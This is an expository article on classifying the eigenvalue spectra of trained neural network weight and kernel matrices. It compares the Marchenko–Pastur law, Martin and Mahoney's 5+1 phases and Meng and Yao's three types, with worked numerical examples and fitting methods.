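# Classifying the eigenvalue spectra of trained neural networks: Marchenko–Pastur, bulk with outliers, and heavy-tailed types in weight and kernel matrices

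## Weight matrices, kernel matrices and the spectrum of pure noise

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, the weight matrix, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The weights start as random numbers, and training changes them in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A trained weight matrix is therefore part leftover noise and part learned structure, and the individual entries do not show which is which. Random matrix theory, the branch of probability that studies large tables of random numbers, predicts how the eigenvalues of a purely random matrix are distributed, so a departure from that prediction is evidence of learned structure.

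Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, modelled a trained matrix as a sum of noise and signal and compared the eigenvalues of weight matrices from well-known image classifiers with the prediction for a random matrix. Some matrices matched the prediction, some matched it except for a few large eigenvalues, and others had a long tail that looked nothing like it. Meng and Yao (2021), in *Impact of classification difficulty on the weight matrices spectra in Deep Learning*, grouped such spectra into three types, which can coexist within a single network. Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, show two layers of one trained vision transformer (an image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of patches). The fitted noise bulk contains 99.73% of the spectrum in one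 layer, where the fit is nearly perfect, and 73% in the other, where the fit is poor.

### The spectrum and the Marchenko–Pastur law

Only square matrices have eigenvalues, and most weight matrices are rectangular, so researchers usually study the product of the weight matrix W and its transpose, WWᵀ. W stretches some directions more than others. The stretching factors are its singular values, and their squares are the eigenvalues of WWᵀ. The *spectrum* of W, or empirical spectral distribution, is the histogram of these eigenvalues. Liao and Mahoney (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, define it as a probability distribution in which each of the n eigenvalues has weight 1/n. Martin and Mahoney use WᵀW, while Meng and Yao use the non-zero eigenvalues of WWᵀ. The two products have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so the choice affects only how many zeros appear. The continuous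 mass that holds nearly all the eigenvalues is the *bulk*, and an isolated eigenvalue beyond its edge is an *outlier*, or spike.

For pure noise the shape of the bulk has been known since 1967, when Marchenko and Pastur published the law that bears their names (MP law below). Let W have p rows and q columns, with p no larger than q, and let its entries be independent with mean zero and variance s². Two numbers matter: the *aspect ratio* c = p/q, and the scale σ² = q·s². As p and q grow with c fixed, the spectrum settles on a deterministic curve with density

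f(x) = √((λ₊ − x)(x − λ₋)) / (2π c σ² x) for x between λ₋ and λ₊, and zero elsewhere,

where the edges of the bulk are

λ± = σ²(1 ± √c)².

The scale σ² is also the average eigenvalue, while c alone fixes how wide the bulk is relative to that average.

A 500 × 2,000 matrix whose entries have variance 1/2000 has σ² = 1 and c = 0.25. Since √c = 0.5, the edges lie at (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25. The density rises steeply from the lower edge, peaks near 0.45 and falls gradually to the upper edge.

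The eigenvalues spread this widely even though each entry of WWᵀ is close to the corresponding entry of the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues all equal 1. Each diagonal entry is a sum of 2,000 squares and is close to 1. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of 2,000 products of unrelated numbers, with a typical size of only 0.022. But every row has 499 of these small entries, and their squares add up to about 0.25. That sum is the variance of the eigenvalues around 1, so their standard deviation is about 0.5. Together, the small entries make the largest eigenvalue about nine times the smallest.

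Comparisons between layers have to account for aspect ratio, because a spectrum may be broad only because the layer is nearly square. With σ² still equal to 1, a square matrix has c = 1 and a bulk that runs from 0 to 4, with many eigenvalues crowded near zero, while a matrix a hundred times longer than it is wide has a bulk from 0.81 to 1.21. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) illustrates this by comparing the MP curve with the eigenvalue histograms of random matrices with one side fixed at 4,000 and the other running from 4,000 to 16,000.

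Software draws every entry of a layer's initial weight matrix independently from one distribution with mean zero and finite variance, so the matrix satisfies this law's assumptions almost by construction. The choice of distribution hardly matters, because each entry of WWᵀ is a sum of many products and the finer details average out. Random matrix theorists call this universality. Liao and Mahoney therefore assume only independent entries with a given mean and variance and with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and Berlyand and colleagues state the theorem for entries with a finite fourth moment. So the law covers both the normal distribution that *SETOL* (2025) describes as typical at initialisation and PyTorch's default uniform distribution, which Meng and Yao used to initialise their networks. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*,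 say that Glorot uniform initialisation, another common choice, gives singular values with the same distribution as those of a Gaussian matrix. The starting spectrum is predictable enough that *Neural Spectral Capacity* (2026) uses the law to score candidate architectures from only their layer dimensions and initialisation variance, without generating any matrices.

After training, the Marchenko–Pastur (MP) law serves as a null hypothesis. Thamm and colleagues call this a "zero information hypothesis", under which deviations from the random prediction indicate learned information. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) accordingly treats singular values inside the fitted MP range as noise and those outside it as signal.

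However, it is safer to infer learning from a deviation than to infer a lack of learning from a spectrum that matches pure noise. In a counterexample from Thamm and colleagues, a teacher network with random weights labels the data, and a student network of the same architecture learns to copy it perfectly. The student has learned everything there was to learn, but its weights are the teacher's random weights, so its spectrum shows no deviation. The split into noise and signal is also an assumption. Berlyand and colleagues call it a modelling device and do not claim that the weights of trained transformers are actually independent noise plus a low-rank signal.

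### Two kernel matrices

A weight spectrum makes no reference to data. Kernel matrices do: they have one row and one column for each training example, and each entry measures how closely the network ties two examples together. The simplest network in which to define them has two layers, d inputs and h hidden units, and computes

f(x) = (1/√h) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x/√d), with i running from 1 to h.

Here wᵢ is the i-th row of the first weight matrix W, vᵢ is the i-th second-layer weight, and φ is the nonlinear activation function. The h values φ(wᵢ·x/√d) are the network's features, its internal representation of the input x.

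The *conjugate kernel* (CK) compares two inputs x and z through those features:

CK(x, z) = (1/h) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x/√d) φ(wᵢ·z/√d).

The kernel matrix governs training when only the last layer is trained. If W is fixed, the output is a weighted sum of fixed features, so the problem is ordinary linear regression, and the fit depends on the features only through their inner products.

The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) compares gradients instead. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the output at x changes when each weight changes slightly, and

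NTK(x, z) = ∇f(x)·∇f(z).

A large entry means that a training step which changes the output at x also changes the output at z. For the two-layer network, differentiation gives an explicit formula, which Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, take as their starting point:

NTK(x, z) = CK(x, z) + (x·z/d) · (1/h) Σᵢ vᵢ² φ′(wᵢ·x/√d) φ′(wᵢ·z/√d).

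The first term comes from the second-layer weights and is exactly the CK. The remainder comes from the first layer and vanishes if W is not trained.

The NTK governs gradient descent on all the weights at once. Let r be the list of errors on the training examples, label minus output, and let K be the current NTK matrix. The errors obey dr/dt = −K r if the loss is half the sum of squared errors and the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous in time. Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, rewrite this equation in terms of eigenvectors to show that each eigenvalue is the rate at which the error shrinks along its eigenvector. If K stays constant, the error along a direction with eigenvalue λ decays as exp(−λt). By time 0.5, a direction with eigenvalue 10 has less than 1% of its error left, while a direction with eigenvalue 0.1 still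 has 95%. The network therefore fits labels quickly when they lie mostly along the leading eigenvectors.

Both kernels here are computed from an actual network of finite width, whereas much of the older theory uses the same names for infinite-width limits. The Marchenko–Pastur law does not automatically apply to these kernels, because all the entries of a kernel matrix depend on the same weights and so are not independent. The spectrum of an untrained kernel must therefore be derived separately.

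### Three ideas about size and training

The theoretical results depend on which quantities go to infinity. In the *proportional limit*, or linear-width regime, the number of training examples n, the input dimension d and the width h all go to infinity while the ratios n/d and h/d approach fixed constants. The older approach sends only the width to infinity. Each entry of the CK is an average over h hidden units, so every entry then converges to a fixed number and the matrix is no longer random. In the proportional limit, individual entries still converge, but the matrix grows with the width and the small errors add up, as in the 500 by 2,000 example. Fan and Wang illustrate the difference with the activation φ(x) = x. At infinite width, the CK becomes the matrix of inner products between inputs, whereas at linear width its spectrum contains additional noise. Wang and colleagues concede that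 the proportional limit is "somewhat impractical" but consider it closer to deployed networks than infinite width.

*Lazy training* is the case in which a network learns while staying close to its linear approximation at initialisation. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, trace it to how the model's output is scaled, not to the model's size alone. If the output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor α, the weights need to move only a distance of order 1/α to reach the targets. Over so short a path the gradients, and with them the NTK, hardly change. For two-layer networks with suitably centred random weights, they prove that training becomes lazy whenever the prefactor of the sum, multiplied by the number of hidden units, tends to infinity. The prefactor 1/√h above meets this condition, since h/√h = √h, so a network of this form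 becomes lazy as its width grows on a fixed task. Training then amounts to regression with the initial NTK, which has a closed-form solution. This makes lazy networks attractive for theory, but their practical value is less clear. When Chizat and colleagues pushed convolutional image classifiers into this regime, accuracy dropped to a level that some classical linear methods also reach.

*Feature learning*, also called the rich regime, is training that changes the internal representation, so that the kernel moves away from its initial value. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes the kernel as evolving toward the target function, which can greatly reduce the data needed when the initial kernel suits the task badly. Chizat and colleagues give a small example in which the true function consists of three hidden units. Gradient descent from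 a small initialisation turns the weights toward the three correct directions. From a large initialisation, the weights move only slightly and never align with those directions, although the network fits the training data almost as exactly. According to Lavie and colleagues, which of these happens in a very wide network depends on the relation between initialisation scale, learning rate and width. Feature learning can help a great deal in the proportional limit, where regression with the initial kernel can recover only the linear part of the target, as Wang and colleagues note from earlier theory.

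### The student–teacher experiments

It is easier to tell which regime a network is in when we know in advance what there is to learn. In a student–teacher experiment, a known function, the teacher, produces the labels, and a network, the student, trains on them. Wang and colleagues draw each input from a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, so the inputs have no preferred direction. The label is the teacher's value plus random noise. The simplest teacher is a *single-index model*, g(x·β), where β is a fixed vector of length one and g is a nonlinear function. Its value depends only on the input's component along β. A *multiple-index model* averages k such terms, one for each of k perpendicular directions. These experiments use k = 5.

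In the main runs the teacher is a single-index model with softplus, a smoothed ramp, as g, plus the term 0.2·‖x‖²/d. Wang and colleagues added this term to make the teacher harder to learn, but it can have little effect. The squared length of a Gaussian vector in 1,000 dimensions is almost constant, so the term varies by only about 0.009 across inputs, while the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. Wang and colleagues report that their findings also hold without the term.

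The student is the two-layer network defined above, with n = 2,000 examples, h = 1,500 hidden units and d = 1,000 inputs. All its weights start as independent standard Gaussians. Its activation function is a version of tanh, normalised and centred so that its average over Gaussian inputs is zero. Without the centring, every entry of the CK would contain the same positive constant, which would give the kernel a large outlier before training, unrelated to the labels.

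The main runs share the same architecture, data and starting weights but use different training methods. Gradient descent (GD) computes each step from the whole training set, here with a learning rate of 5. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch for each step, and Wang and colleagues run it twice, with learning rates of 0.1 and 22. Adam, an adaptive method run with a learning rate of 0.092, also rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. The closed-form lazy solution on the same data is the benchmark, since a student that predicts new data better than this solution has done more than fit the data with its initial kernel.

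This design largely avoids the problem of the random teacher. A single-index teacher has only one direction, β, for the student to learn, so an experimenter who knows β can measure its *alignment* with the leading singular vector of the student's weights. The noise baseline is also explicit. The network uses W only as W/√d, a 1,500 by 1,000 matrix whose entries have variance 1/1000. Its aspect ratio is 2/3 and its scale σ² is 1.5, so before training the MP bulk runs from about 0.05 to 4.95.

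## The three types and their differing definitions

The three types condense a longer list from Martin and Mahoney, who model a weight matrix as noise plus signal, W ≈ W_rand + Δ, and describe how the spectrum changes as the signal Δ grows larger and more complicated. They distinguish five phases of training and add one pathological phase, hence the name "5+1". They call their taxonomy visual, and most of the definitions do depend on how a histogram looks beside a fitted MP curve.

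In the *Random-like* phase, the MP law fits the whole spectrum. The largest eigenvalue sits at the bulk edge λ₊, within a fluctuation of order M^(−2/3), where M is the smaller dimension of the matrix. Any signal Δ is too weak to show. In *Bleeding-out*, a thin spread of eigenvalues appears just past the edge, with more of them than chance would produce. It is hard to tell from a single matrix whether any one of them belongs to the bulk, so Martin and Mahoney suggest training the network several times from different starting weights and pooling the eigenvalues, which makes the excess visible as a bump. In *Bulk+Spikes*, a handful of eigenvalues lie well beyond the edge while the MP law still fits the rest. Δ then has low rank, and λ₊ sets a size scale that separates signal above it from noise below.

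In *Bulk-decay*, that scale starts to fail. An MP curve drops steeply into its upper edge, but here the density flattens into a long tail, with much more mass past any plausible edge and spikes farther out. In the *Heavy-tailed* phase, no choice of λ₊ works. The spectrum resembles that of a random matrix with heavy-tailed entries, although Martin and Mahoney use such a matrix only as a model and attribute the tail to strong correlations between the weights. *Rank-collapse*, the "+1", is a prediction about over-regularised networks, which are constrained too strongly to small weights. One or a few very large eigenvalues dominate, and many of the others fall to zero.

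The MP soft rank orders the phases. It is the fitted bulk edge divided by the largest eigenvalue, λ₊/λ_max. It equals 1 for a purely random matrix and shrinks as outliers move away from the bulk. Martin and Mahoney set it to 0 where they find no MP bulk. They also use the phases to compare finished networks, some of which never leave the early phases, so "phase" does not always mean a stage in time.

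### Which networks showed which phases

Martin and Mahoney retrained LeNet5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, on the MNIST handwritten digits to a test accuracy of 99.25%. They then examined a fully connected layer with a 2,450 by 500 weight matrix. An MP curve fits the bulk of the eigenvalues up to about 3.5. A small share of the eigenvalues lies between 3.5 and 5, and clear outliers extend from 5 to about 25, which gives a soft rank of roughly 0.14. They label the layer Bulk+Spikes with Bleeding-out at the edge, so one matrix can show two phases at once.

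AlexNet, the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, differs from LeNet5 in how its eigenvalues are distributed below the largest one. The eigenvalues of its first fully connected layer reach about 30, only slightly farther than in LeNet5, but there is no visible bulk edge. Martin and Mahoney describe this layer as Bulk-decay turning into Heavy-tailed, and the other two fully connected layers as Heavy-tailed. The fitted power-law exponents of the three layers are 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02.

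InceptionV3, a later image classifier, fits the scheme less well. One of its layers has a spectrum with two humps. No MP curve fits it, and Martin and Mahoney leave open whether it is truly heavy-tailed or only looks that way because of the second hump. The final layer's spectrum has a much fainter second hump. They call this spectrum "fat" or Heavy-Tailed in their summary but cite it as an example of Bulk-decay elsewhere in the paper.

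Except in InceptionV3, Martin and Mahoney found heavy tails in almost all the layers they examined, which were fully connected layers of pretrained image classifiers and more than 80 linear layers of language-processing models. The exponents were between 2 and 4 in over 80% of these layers. They also produced all five main phases in one layer of a reduced AlexNet by changing only the batch size, the number of examples used in each training step. The layer was Random-like at batch sizes of 250 and above, Bleeding-out at 100, and Bulk+Spikes at 32, and by 2 it had passed through Bulk-decay to Heavy-tailed. To produce Rank-collapse, they had to put an extreme penalty on the size of the weights.

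### Three versions of the shorter scheme

In November 2021, Meng and Yao reduced the classification to three types in *Implicit Data-Driven Regularization in Deep Neural Networks under SGD*, the first preprint of the paper that later appeared as *Impact of classification difficulty on the weight matrices spectra in Deep Learning*. They sorted the spectra of fully trained networks into an MP type, an MP type with a few "bleeding out" outliers (MPB), and a heavy-tailed type (HT). They ordered the types MP, MPB, HT by increasing regularisation, by which they meant structure that training creates in the weights.

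Outliers are part of the definition here, since only they distinguish MPB from MP. The preprint does not apply this definition consistently. Its summary of the experiments on data with K classes reports K−1 or K outliers at every level of data quality, including the level at which the type is plain MP, so a spectrum with seven outliers could evidently still count as MP.

In an April 2022 revision, under the new title, Meng and Yao renamed the types Light Tail (LT), Bulk Transition (BT) and Heavy Tail (HT), but left the middle row of the summary table as "MP+Bleed out". In the published version, dated December 2022, that row reads "Bulk Transition period". BT thus replaced MPB in the table, although the two are defined differently. The journal's website lists the paper under 2023, so later papers may cite it with that year.

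The published types describe only the bulk. An LT bulk closely matches an MP curve, an HT bulk departs from it strongly, and BT covers the more complex shapes in between. Meng and Yao record the outliers separately in the label XX(m,n), where XX is the bulk type and m and n are the numbers of outliers in two groups, ordered by increasing eigenvalue.

The two groups of outliers come from the classes in the data. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, traced the outliers in the spectra of deep classifiers to class structure. Following Papyan, Meng and Yao expect one outlier from the overall mean of the data and K−1 from the differences between classes. There are K−1 because, with classes of equal size, the K deviations from the overall mean add up to zero, so any one of them follows from the others. With eight classes, BT(1,7) means a transitional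 bulk, then the single outlier, then the group of seven farther out. In HT(7,1), the group is nearer the bulk and the single outlier is beyond it. In HT(0,8) the two merge into one cluster, in HT(0,7) only the group of seven is visible, and in HT(0,0) all the outliers lie within the bulk.

In the 2023 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues credit Meng and Yao with the types "Marčenko-Pastur law, bulk with (few) outliers, and heavy-tailed spectra". These types match those in Meng and Yao's first preprint, although Wang and colleagues cite the published paper. They extend the scheme to kernel matrices. Because these do not start out with an MP spectrum, they change the standard of comparison and compare each matrix after training with the same matrix before training. Their types are an invariant bulk, a bulk plus spike, and a heavy tail.

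An ordinary weight matrix starts with an MP spectrum, and the two standards usually agree, but they can give different answers. If training only halved every weight, each eigenvalue would drop to a quarter of its old value. An MP curve with a smaller scale σ² would fit perfectly, so the spectrum would be LT, but an analyst who required an unchanged distribution could not call it invariant. The opposite happens with weights initialised from the Cauchy distribution, which Wang and colleagues also tried. Cauchy variables have no finite variance, so the spectrum is heavy-tailed before the first training step. If training left it unchanged, it would be both invariant and heavy-tailed.

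Wang and colleagues also distinguish outliers from tails differently. They regard a heavy tail as an extreme case of bulk plus spikes, in which a fraction of the eigenvalues has moved out of the initial bulk. In one experiment they treat the top 100 eigenvalues as the tail. On this view the two types differ in degree, and the definition doesn't specify how many spikes make a tail.

### One scale, two criteria

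Meng and Yao use different criteria for the two borders between HT, BT and LT. They separate BT from LT with a statistic that measures the bulk's distance from the MP law. A spectrum passes from HT to BT when the group of K−1 class outliers has become "large enough" relative to the single outlier and the bulk edge. They describe the bulk as heavy-tailed on both sides of this second border. The choice between HT and BT therefore depends on where the outliers are, although the labels were meant to describe only the bulk.

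The tables in the April 2022 revision make this concrete. For one layer of a network trained on eight classes, Meng and Yao list these labels as the classes move farther apart:

HT(0,1) → HT(7,1) → HT(0,8) → BT(1,7) → LT(1,7) → LT(0,8) → LT(0,7).

Over the first four labels, the group of seven moves outward. It starts inside the bulk, emerges below the single outlier, reaches it and then passes it, at which point HT becomes BT. Between BT(1,7) and LT(1,7), the outliers keep their order and only the bulk changes. In the tables for five and eight classes at the standard batch size of 64, every change from HT to BT is also a change from (0,K) to (1,K−1). The revision defined the border only by the distance between the group and the bulk edge. The published definition also includes the single outlier, which matches the tables better.

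A heavy-tailed bulk can therefore have outliers, as in HT(0,8), and a light-tailed bulk usually does. In these tables, only one layer, from a run with a batch size of 256, is labeled LT(0,0), which denotes a spectrum of pure noise.

The border between HT and BT also depends on the number of classes, which is not part of the spectrum. A regression network, such as the student in the student–teacher experiments, has no classes, so the border is undefined. In a language model, each of the tens of thousands of possible next tokens is a class. There are often more of these than a weight matrix has eigenvalues, in which case a separate group of K−1 outliers cannot exist. With two classes, the notation (1,1) is ambiguous because it does not show which outlier is which.

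Meng and Yao introduced BT but had difficulty applying it consistently. In the April 2022 revision, they classify LeNet and the reduced AlexNet, trained on MNIST with a batch size of 16, as LT when summarising their results but as BT in the detailed results. They also use BT both for LeNet spectra that differ only slightly from the MP law and for ones they describe as similar to HT.

None of these papers matches each of the six phases to one of the three types. In the table below, entries marked with an asterisk are interpretations of the definitions. The other entries are based on a shared name or an explicit statement.

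| 5+1 phase | First preprint (2021) | Published paper (2022) | Comparison with own start (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-like | MP | LT(0,0)* | Invariant bulk, if the start was MP* |
| Bleeding-out | MPB | LT with outliers near the edge* | Invariant bulk or bulk plus spike* |
| Bulk+Spikes | MPB* | LT with outliers, such as LT(1,7)* | Bulk plus spike |
| Bulk-decay | HT* | BT, or HT if the class group is not clear of the bulk* | Heavy tail* |
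| Heavy-tailed | HT | HT, or BT if the class group stands clear* | Heavy tail |
| Rank-collapse | None of the three* | None of the three (separate label RC in the April 2022 revision) | None of the three* |

The two versions of Meng and Yao's paper define the middle type very differently. A noise bulk with a few outliers is the middle type in the first preprint but the lowest type in the published paper, where the middle type has a bulk that no longer follows the MP law. The LeNet5 layer described above would be MPB under the preprint's definitions, LT with outliers under the published paper's, and bulk plus spike under those of Wang and colleagues. Counts of middle-type layers from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

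### Hard cases

The term "rank collapse" has two meanings. Martin and Mahoney define it as a large mass of eigenvalues at zero, while Meng and Yao define it as a single outlier so large that the bulk looks like a needle in the plot. The scale of the axis alone can produce this needle. If a bulk that runs from 0.25 to 2.25 shares a plot with an outlier at 500, it takes up 0.4% of the width, yet it may follow the MP law exactly and the matrix may have full rank.

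A spectrum can have zero eigenvalues whatever the shape of its tail. Martin and Mahoney found that 6 of 24 pretrained image-classifier layers had a smallest singular value close to zero. Their spectra were still heavy-tailed, even in the worst case, where 15% of the eigenvalues were zero. Rank loss is therefore better treated as a separate property than as the last step after heavy tails. The three-way scheme cannot detect it, because Meng and Yao classify only the non-zero eigenvalues.

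The classification of a weight matrix with a clearly heavy-tailed bulk and five clear outliers depends on the scheme. Under the first preprint it is HT, because MPB requires an MP bulk. Among the 5+1 phases it is closest to Bulk-decay, which combines heavy-tailed mass beyond the edge with some spikes. Under the published scheme, the label depends on the number of classes in the data. With six classes, the five outliers can be the complete class group, and the label is BT(0,5) if they lie far enough out. With five classes, they can be the group of four plus the single outlier, which gives HT(0,5), a label that occurs in the tables. With ten classes, five outliers match neither of the counts used in the notation, nine and ten. For Wang and colleagues, the spectrum is a heavy tail if training produced the heavy bulk, and a bulk plus spikes if the bulk was there from the start, because the five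 outliers are then the only change. Reporting the shape of the bulk, the number of outliers and the reference curve avoids all of these disputes.

A square matrix poses a different problem, because its MP density is infinite at zero. With c = 1 and σ² = 1 the density is

f(x) = √(4 − x) / (2π√x) for x between 0 and 4,

which behaves like 1/(π√x) for small x. About 6% of the eigenvalues lie below 0.01. On a plot with logarithmic axes the density near zero even falls along a straight line, as a power law does. Meng and Yao nonetheless classify this spectrum as LT, because its right edge is regular. That is the sensible choice: a heavy tail concerns the large eigenvalues, and here they stop at 4.

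A square matrix can have a real heavy tail. The second fully connected layer of AlexNet is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and Martin and Mahoney could find no good MP fit for it even when they adjusted both the aspect ratio and the scale. Its exponent, 2.25, is almost the same as the 2.29 of the previous layer, whose matrix is more than twice as long as it is wide.

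## How a measured spectrum is assigned to a type

To assign a trained weight matrix to a type, an analyst extracts and scales the matrix, computes its eigenvalues, and fits an MP curve to them, then checks whether the largest eigenvalues lie beyond the edge of that curve and whether the upper tail follows a power law. Each step involves choices, some of which can change the assigned type.

### Extracting the matrix and fitting the curve

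A fully connected layer's weights already form a matrix, but a convolutional layer's weights form a four-dimensional array, with one small filter for each pair of input and output channels. Hu and colleagues, in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, take one matrix for each position in the filter, so a layer with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3 × 3 filters gives nine square matrices. An analyst could also flatten the same array into a single 512 by 4,608 matrix. Its aspect ratio is 1/9 rather than 1, so even pure noise has a different spectrum in the two layouts.

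Textbook MP curves usually assume σ² = 1, that is, entries with variance 1/q, but Glorot initialisation uses the variance 2/(p + q). For the 4,096 by 384 layer of the reduced AlexNet, this makes σ² about 1.83, so the noise bulk ends near 3.1 instead of 1.7. An analyst who didn't adjust for this difference would mistake about half of the noise for signal. Martin and Mahoney rescale for this reason, and add that the variance may also drift during training.

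The shape of the matrix fixes c, so only σ² has to be estimated to fit an MP curve. In pure noise, the average eigenvalue gives σ², but outliers inflate this estimate. Suppose the 500 by 2,000 noise matrix from the first section acquires one outlier at 9. The average rises from 1 to 1.016, and the fitted edge moves from 2.25 to about 2.29. Martin and Mahoney suggest randomly shuffling the entries of the matrix, which destroys any learned arrangement but keeps the sum of squares, and fitting an MP curve to the result. This slightly overestimates the variance of the bulk, so they subtract the sum of the outliers divided by the number of eigenvalues. Here that gives 1.016 − 9/500 = 0.998.

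The correction requires a list of outliers, which depends on the fit. Martin and Mahoney recommend choosing the edge λ₊ by eye and computing σ² = λ₊/(1 + √c)². When they pooled ten training runs of the reduced AlexNet, two choices of λ₊ looked reasonable. The first matched the visible edge of the bulk but left a gap under the fitted curve just inside that edge, and it gave nine outliers. The second matched the density just inside the edge and gave eighteen outliers, nine of them barely past the fitted edge. They prefer the second if the bulk follows the MP law, but the difference is hard to see in a single run. They leave open how to automate the choice.

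### Meng and Yao's distance from the MP law

Meng and Yao replaced visual judgement of the bulk with a number. They devised it to decide when to stop training, and also use it to separate LT from BT. Given n non-zero eigenvalues, they draw a histogram p̂ with

M = 2⌊n^(1/3)⌋

bins, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and measure the area between the histogram and the fitted MP density:

ŝ = ∫ |p̂(x) − f(x)| dx, taken from the lower to the upper edge of the bulk.

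This is the L1 distance. It is 0 for a perfect match and 2 for two distributions that do not overlap at all. The spectrum departs from the MP law if ŝ exceeds

s* = 0.4 · √(ln n) / n^(1/3).

For n = 500, the cube root is 7.94, so the histogram has 14 bins. The square root of ln 500 is 2.49, and the threshold is 0.4 × 2.49 / 7.94, or about 0.126. Half of the L1 distance is the share of the mass that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so the spectrum crosses the threshold when about 31 of its 500 eigenvalues would have to change bins.

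The form of the threshold comes from a proof that the distance shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n)/n^(1/3) when the eigenvalues follow the MP law. The proof treats the eigenvalues as independent draws from the MP density, but the eigenvalues of a random matrix repel one another, so they are spaced much more evenly than independent draws. With 500 eigenvalues, the count in a bin that should hold 36 would typically be off by about 6 if the draws were independent, but it is off by only about 1 in an actual random matrix. The spacings between neighbouring eigenvalues can also serve as a test for noise.

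For 500 independent draws, miscounts alone would produce an average distance of about 0.12, and roughly half of all pure-noise samples would come close to the threshold or cross it. Meng and Yao report much smaller distances in their simulations, mostly between 0.15 and 0.25 times √(ln n)/n^(1/3), or 0.05 to 0.08 for n = 500. These values are plausible for real random matrices, where most of the distance comes from approximating a smooth curve with 14 flat steps. The threshold is therefore usable, but the simulations support it more than the proof does.

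The constant 0.4 is also a matter of judgement. The largest simulated value corresponded to 0.35, so Meng and Yao chose a slightly higher constant, and they consider anything up to 0.6 acceptable. They tested 0.4 and 0.6 on two layers each of LeNet and the reduced AlexNet, at five batch sizes. On MNIST, 6 of the 20 layers crossed the threshold during training at 0.4, but only 2 did at 0.6. On CIFAR10, a harder set of small colour photographs, the count fell only from 15 to 13. The choice of constant matters mainly for layers whose spectra depart mildly from the MP law.

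A more serious difficulty is the reference curve itself. Meng and Yao estimate the edges of the bulk from the smallest eigenvalue a and the largest eigenvalue b. Both parameters then follow:

σ = (√b + √a)/2 and √c = (√b − √a)/(√b + √a).

This ignores the known shape of the matrix, and a single outlier can make the estimates badly wrong. In the 500 by 2,000 example with an outlier at 9, the formulas give σ² = 3.06 and c = 0.51, when the true values are 1 and 0.25. The stretched curve has only about 53% of its mass below 2.75, where 499 of the 500 eigenvalues lie. The distance is then at least 0.93, seven times the threshold, even though the bulk is pure noise.

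The paper's main text does not mention this problem, but the algorithm in its appendix deals with it by removing outliers before computing the distance. The algorithm sorts the eigenvalues, computes the average gap between neighbours, and treats everything beyond a gap more than seven times that average as an outlier. In the example, the average gap is about 0.018, so the cut-off is 0.12, and the algorithm easily removes an outlier 6.75 beyond the bulk.

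The rule is less reliable near the edge. Without the outlier, the average gap is 0.004 and the cut-off is 0.028. Eigenvalues are sparser near the edge of a noise bulk, where the gap between the two largest also averages about 0.028, so the algorithm will often remove the top eigenvalue of a pure-noise matrix. This barely affects the distance, but it makes the rule a poor way to count outliers. Very large outliers cause the opposite error. If 500 eigenvalues extend to 25, as in the LeNet5 layer, the cut-off is about 0.35, and outliers within that distance of the bulk stay in the sample and stretch the reference curve.

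The histogram also differs between the main text and the appendix. The main text uses bins of equal width, which is the case the proof covers. The algorithm in the appendix uses bins that hold equal numbers of eigenvalues, about 35 each for n = 500. Anyone who wants to reproduce Meng and Yao's labels should follow the algorithm.

### Testing the edge

The largest eigenvalue needs its own test because the distance, computed with the outliers removed, describes only the bulk. Even if the outliers stayed in and the reference curve were correct, one eigenvalue in 500 would change the distance very little.

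For an infinitely large noise matrix, the upper edge of the MP spectrum is λ₊. In a finite matrix, the largest eigenvalue fluctuates around a point near λ₊, and the *Tracy–Widom law* describes these fluctuations. The MP density falls to zero like a square root near the edge, so the expected number of eigenvalues within a small distance δ of the edge is proportional to n·δ^(3/2). This number is about 1 when δ is of order n^(−2/3), so the typical size of the fluctuations is also of order n^(−2/3).

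Meng and Yao give the exact centring and scaling. For a p by q matrix whose entries have variance 1/q, the largest eigenvalue has the reference point

μ = (√(q−1) + √p)² / q

and the scale

τ = (√(q−1) + √p) · (1/√(q−1) + 1/√p)^(1/3) / q,

and (λ_max − μ)/τ follows the Tracy–Widom law as the matrix grows. For the 500 by 2,000 matrix, μ is 2.249 and τ is 0.0136. The law puts 95% of its probability below 0.98 and 99% below 2.02, so the largest eigenvalue of pure noise stays below 2.263 in 95% of cases and below 2.277 in 99%. An eigenvalue of 2.30 is only 2% past the MP edge, yet noise would hardly ever produce it.

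Martin and Mahoney consider the law generally inapplicable to trained networks, because a single training run gives one matrix and so only one largest eigenvalue. One value is enough to reject noise if it lies far beyond the edge and σ² is known. After training, however, σ² has to be estimated from the fit, and even a small error in it can change the test's result. An error of 1% moves the edge by 0.0225, which is more than the scale τ. The single outlier at 9 raised the average eigenvalue by 1.6%, and an error of that size in σ² is enough to hide a weaker outlier at 2.30.

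Repeated training helps with such borderline cases. The largest eigenvalue of a noise bulk varies between runs according to the Tracy–Widom law, while a clearly detached outlier varies roughly like a Gaussian variable. Martin and Mahoney propose using this difference to tell Bulk+Spikes from Bleeding-out. Most outliers can be classified without repeated training. For weight matrices in their networks, whose smaller dimension is about 400 or more, they estimate edge fluctuations of 0.02 or less, and the clear outliers of the LeNet5 layer lie at least 1.5 beyond its bulk.

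### Fitting a power law to the tail

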